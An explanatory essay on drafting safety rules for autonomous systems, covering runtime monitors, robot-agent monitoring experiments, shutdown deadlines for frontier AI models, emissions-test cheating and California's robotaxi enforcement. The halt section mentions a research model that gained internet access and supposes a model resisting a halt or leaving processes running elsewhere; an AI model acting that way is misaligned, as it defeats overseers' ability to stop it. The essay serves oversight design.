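A machine can block a command, but it cannot always keep the world in a required condition. For example, if a rule requires a flat to stay above 18 degrees, a checking program between the heating agent and the boiler can block every command to switch the heating off. The flat may still cool to 16 degrees because the boiler breaks down, somebody leaves a window open, or the program's model of the building is wrong.

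Ghoroghi concludes from this that a certified fallback, such as a plain thermostat, must control the building when the program refuses a command, and that monitoring must continue after the program permits one, to detect any later breach. A drafter can therefore forbid a command absolutely, but should specify an acceptable failure rate for a rule about temperature or distance.

Physical margins also run out. If a cable has 40 kilowatts to spare and each car charger requests 7, a program that checks requests one at a time will permit five and refuse the sixth. Each charging agent then benefits from requesting power early, whether or not its car needs it, so the rule must specify how to share the margin.

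*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a safety rule for a nuclear inspection robot's stop command. The robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. A program separate from the navigation software applies the rule, and the researchers used a model checker to verify that program's decisions. They did not verify the sensor processing or the software that carries messages within the robot.

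A robot can also correctly decide to stop and still make contact. With a delay of 0.05 seconds and braking of 2 m/s² (invented values), the robot stops within 5 centimetres only if it was moving at about 0.35 m/s or less. A regulator who wants no contact has to limit the speed as well.

### How a runtime monitor works

A runtime monitor repeats the same few steps many times a second:

1. It observes the surroundings and the action that the main controller proposes.
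2. It predicts what could happen if the machine took that action.
3. It compares the prediction with the rule.
4. It allows the action, corrects it, or hands control to a simple safe controller.
5. It records the decision and keeps watching.

Consider a warehouse robot that wants to drive at 1.5 m/s towards a worker. The rule requires it to be able to stop before the two meet, even if the worker walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the robot brakes at 2 m/s². At speed v, the separation formula for robot arms, without its allowances, gives a required gap of

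0.1v + v²/4 + 1.6 × (0.1 + v/2)

At 1.5 m/s the robot needs 2.07 metres.

| Gap to the worker | Highest permitted speed | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 2.0 m/s | Allows 1.5 m/s |
| 2.0 m | 1.45 m/s | Reduces the speed to 1.45 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.34 m/s | Reduces the speed to 0.34 m/s |
| 0.15 m | None | Hands over to the controller that stops the robot |

In the last row, even a stationary robot breaks the rule, because the worker can walk 16 centimetres before the next check. The monitor can still order a stop, but no command can guarantee the required gap.

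Engineers call the arrangement with a trusted fallback the Simplex architecture. It lets a maker use a learned controller that nobody can verify, provided the simple fallback controller takes over early enough and responds safely. Stopping is usually safe for a shelf-carrying robot, but a car in the fast lane or a two-legged humanoid needs some other fallback, which the maker has to design and test.

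### Two experiments from 2026

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* tested its "unless" rules for a care robot while the enforcement software was running. The researchers generated 750 random situations, and the software chose the action the rules prescribed in all of them. It took 76 milliseconds on average and at most 104.

The test program supplied each situation directly, so the robot never had to work out whether a patient was in pain. The perfect score therefore shows that the researchers translated their rules correctly, but it does not measure the robot's perception. They also demonstrated one of the rules on a real humanoid robot.

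A patient would not notice a delay of 76 milliseconds, but a car at 50 km/h travels about a metre in that time. In further tests with artificial sets of rules, the rule engine's checking time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, so doubling the clauses roughly quadrupled the time. This hardly matters for the care robot's nine rules, but a system with a whole traffic code would need a faster method or would have to check only the rules that apply on the current road.

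*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor for AI agents that control robots. Before the robot moves, the monitor checks whether the agent is allowed to use the requested ability in that place, and it can reduce the force or speed. It then tracks the movement and, if something goes wrong, can pause, retry, return the robot to a safe position or call a person. The tests used a simulated robot arm with a mobile base and ran 1,000 trials for each method. Half of the trials included an unauthorised action, and the rest included a problem that arose later, such as excessive force or a person coming close.

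| | Fixed rules before the action | Fuller check before the action | Fuller check, then monitoring and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions blocked | 59.5% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Later violations detected | 0 | 0 | 61.3% |
| Unsafe actions that continued | 100% | 100% | 22.2% |
| Recovery from failures | 46.0% | 32.0 to 38.3% | 90.7% |

The monitor detected only 24.8 per cent of the cases in which a person came too close. It checked for people only in workplaces listed in its settings as shared with humans, so one wrong setting could leave a worker unprotected.

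The overall detection rate of 61.3 per cent is weak evidence about real robots, because it largely reflects the sensitivity Qin and colleagues set for each simulated workplace. Sensitivity was the probability that the monitor would detect a violation. At the highest sensitivity, the monitor detected 96.4 per cent of violations and no unsafe action continued. The researchers kept the sensitivity lower in some workplaces to avoid false alarms, but when comparing settings they do not report how many false alarms each one causes.

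The software refused none of the 493 legitimate requests. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the simulation's clear boundary between permitted and forbidden actions, and expect wrongful refusals in practice. Checking each action beforehand took less than a millionth of a second, though on a real robot, messages between programs would typically add 100 to 500 millionths of a second per call. Delay therefore matters less than wrongful refusals. A monitor that checks ten commands a second and wrongly blocks one in 1,000 would interrupt the robot every 100 seconds on average, often enough that its owner would soon want to switch the monitor off.

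### A stop order with a deadline

In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. The company reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down "promptly". OpenAI's figure shows that a law could instead set a specific time limit, which an inspector could check by timing a shutdown.

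The inspector would still have to settle what the 35 seconds cover, because they begin only when the order is given. If staff need ten minutes to notice a problem and five more to decide to halt the model, the halt itself accounts for less than 4 per cent of the time the model keeps running. A legal requirement should therefore also require a test of how quickly staff detect a staged incident, and name the people who may order a halt without asking anyone else.

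Checking only that a model's output has stopped can also miss a program that the model may have started on another computer and that is still running. The inspector could have a test model start a harmless process just before the halt and see whether that process ends too. The number of copies also matters, because 1,000 agents that each act once every five seconds can take 7,000 more actions in 35 seconds.

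A single successful halt at a quiet time would prove little. The inspector should order halts without warning, at busy times, with part of the network disconnected, and with a test model instructed to resist. Even 300 successful halts in a row would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100 under the conditions tested.

California already sets deadlines of this kind for driverless cars. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that companies must answer emergency workers within 30 seconds, and must direct their cars to leave an emergency area within two minutes of a message from local officials. (The DMV is the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.)

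The two-minute limit applies to how quickly a company directs its cars to leave, not how quickly they leave, so a company could meet it while its cars still blocked a fire engine. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, cars from Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Dispatchers made 31 calls to get cars moved, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes.

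### How makers game a precise test

Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised the American emissions test, partly because the steering wheel stayed still during the simulated drive. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during the test but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Coglianese notes in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* that the company evaded the standard for seven years. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment.

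Coglianese and Nash show in *The Law of the Test* (2017) that regulators had seen something similar before. In the 1990s, makers of diesel truck engines programmed the engines to meet the limit in the laboratory and pollute more on the motorway. They connect both episodes to the freedom that a performance requirement gives firms. The regulator observes the result only under test conditions, and the firm controls what happens everywhere else.

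A firm can exploit the gap without breaking the law. Coglianese calls this "teaching to the test". A robotaxi maker could train its cars mainly on an authority's published scenarios and pass without cheating, even if the cars improved little on other roads.

Reporting thresholds create the same temptation. California now requires companies to report when a test vehicle on a faster road brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s. A company that capped braking at 4.9 m/s² would have no hard braking to report, but its cars would need 23 metres to stop from 15 m/s, compared with 16 metres at 7 m/s².

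After the Volkswagen scandal, the US Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers that it would add tests under conditions drivers could reasonably be expected to encounter. The European Union had already been preparing road tests, and it made them binding for new types of car from September 2017. At first it let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. Since September 2020 the European Commission has also been able to test cars itself and fine a maker up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules.

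Unannounced tests are harder to game but give honest makers less certainty. A regulator can reduce that uncertainty by publishing the full range of speeds, distances and weather, then drawing tests from that range at random. Makers then know what their cars must handle, and an engineer can repeat any test under identical conditions, as American courts require of a federal vehicle standard.

### Waymo and the "imminent hazard" power

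The California DMV's response to Waymo's freeway incidents in 2026 shows how authorities enforce a broad duty. On 5 November, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the order followed restrictions and corrections made after similar incidents in May. The order covers commercial rides and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

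The authorities involved had different powers:

| Who can act | Legal basis | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | The state permit that a driverless car needs | Limits on roads, hours, weather or fleet size, at once if there is an imminent hazard |
| NHTSA, the federal vehicle regulator | The maker's duty to report and repair safety defects | Recalls that cover affected vehicles in every state |
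| Police | State traffic law | A notice to the company about an alleged violation |

The regulations that the California DMV adopted in April 2026 let it restrict a permit immediately, without first showing that a car broke a particular driving rule. The company has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime.

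Before April, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. When cars from Waymo's rival Cruise blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the department negotiated with Cruise, which agreed to halve its fleet. That October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. The company lost its permit over claims that it had shown officials video of the incident only up to the dragging. Officials may hesitate to use a penalty that closes a business, so a smaller one can be more useful.

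Federal law applies to the vehicle instead of the permit. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo paused freeway rides in May and filed a recall report in June describing more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones. Waymo resumed the rides later in the year. By 30 November it had issued two more safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

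California's regulations connect the two systems. A company that files a federal defect report must send the DMV a copy the same day. The DMV can also immediately suspend cars under an open recall that concerns the driving system. The ban applies only in California, but Waymo chose to pause freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

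Fortune reported in November that Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers in the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles. This is strong evidence about Waymo's driving as a whole, but it doesn't contradict the DMV. If human drivers had one injury crash per million miles (an invented rate), they would have had 270 over that distance and Waymo about 49. The Burlingame incident injured nobody, so a hundred more like it would leave the 49 unchanged, and a car that drove into a road crew and hurt five workers would add only one crash.

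Waymo's defenders could argue that the ban will move some passengers into cars with human drivers, who crash more often. If the 82 per cent figure held on freeways, the ban could cause more injuries than it prevented. But the figure combines freeways with city streets, and the danger in a work zone falls on people who did not choose to ride. A narrower order, such as a ban during the hours when crews usually work, might have kept more of the benefit. The DMV had some reason to go further, because earlier corrections had not stopped the incursions.

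A broad power is harder to use when deciding whether to let the cars back. The DMV wants Waymo to show that its system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo can't tell from "reliably" when it has done enough. If its cars passed a thousand closures without an incursion, that would support an incursion rate below about 3 in 1,000, and the DMV would have to decide whether that is low enough. The regulations also refer to verifying that a company "has described" how it dealt with the deficiencies. A description is easy to supply, so the department should insist on test results, especially after a first correction has failed.

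### Traffic notices for cars without a driver

A traffic ticket normally goes to the driver, but a robotaxi has none. Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" instead (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). The officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration papers. The company then has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer saw a clear danger of injury. The DMV can ask for video and for data on the car's speed, braking and steering.

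A notice carries no set penalty. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of driverless cars, told ABC7 News (*Driverless cars can now get citations*) that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that keeping score may be enough to motivate it. The score needs to include mileage as well as notices, because a fleet that doubles its mileage and receives 50 per cent more notices has cut its rate per mile by a quarter.

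The state may not get an accurate record of these notices, because police do not have to send the DMV copies. The DMV therefore relies on each company to submit evidence against itself. Requiring police to send copies would cost little and would let the DMV find any notice a company had failed to forward.

### When to revise the requirement

California's first rules for driverless cars took effect in April 2018 and received their most significant update in April 2026. The revision took 20 months from the first draft to adoption. Companies no longer have to report every "disengagement" (when the automated system switches off or a test driver takes over). Instead, they report system failures and cars stuck in traffic. The DMV had previously learned about stuck cars only from social media and the news.

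A requirement can set a review date, an event that triggers an earlier review, or both. California's frontier AI law, for example, requires yearly recommendations on whether to update its definitions. A date prevents officials from forgetting a rule that causes no scandal, but a serious defect may need fixing sooner. Keeping the old rule in force during the review is safer than letting it expire, since a delay would otherwise leave no rule at all.

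For work zones, a drafter could write: "The authority shall review this requirement every two years, and within 90 days if one maker's vehicles enter three closed work zones in any 12 months." The numbers are invented, but the incursions described in Waymo's June recall report would have triggered a review well before November.

Some rules should be harder to change than others. The software that enforces the care robot's rules can load a new set while the robot is working. This helps when a clinic changes its routine, but it could also let a busy manager delete the duty to call a nurse. Ghoroghi suggests protecting a rule when the worst harm to absent people from letting those present change it would outweigh the delay and rigidity of a stricter procedure. Staff could then adjust the patient's one-minute rest themselves, but would need outside approval to remove the call to the nurse.

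Exemptions and equivalence clauses make room for new designs between revisions of a requirement. An exemption releases a maker from a duty, while an equivalence clause lets the maker achieve the same level of safety another way. California's regulations contain a different kind of exception. Companies must certify that their cars are designed to obey traffic law "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of people in the car or on the road. A car may therefore cross a solid line to avoid a child, but the company could also invoke the exception after a manoeuvre that only saved time. The authority should require a record of each use of the exception and publish the reasons it accepts.

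Several signs suggest that a requirement needs changing:

- Products pass the test but perform much worse in use, as Volkswagen's cars did.
- The same incident recurs after the regulator has accepted a correction.
- The harm moves to people the test left out. American regulators first tested airbags with dummies the size of an average man, and airbags that met the standard created additional risks for children and small adults. A later test addressed this.
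- People defeat the safeguard because it gets in their way. Child-resistant medicine bottles were so hard to open that some adults left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Regulators eventually required that adults be able to open them too.
- Most makers ask for the same exemption, as might happen with a brake pedal in a car that nobody drives.
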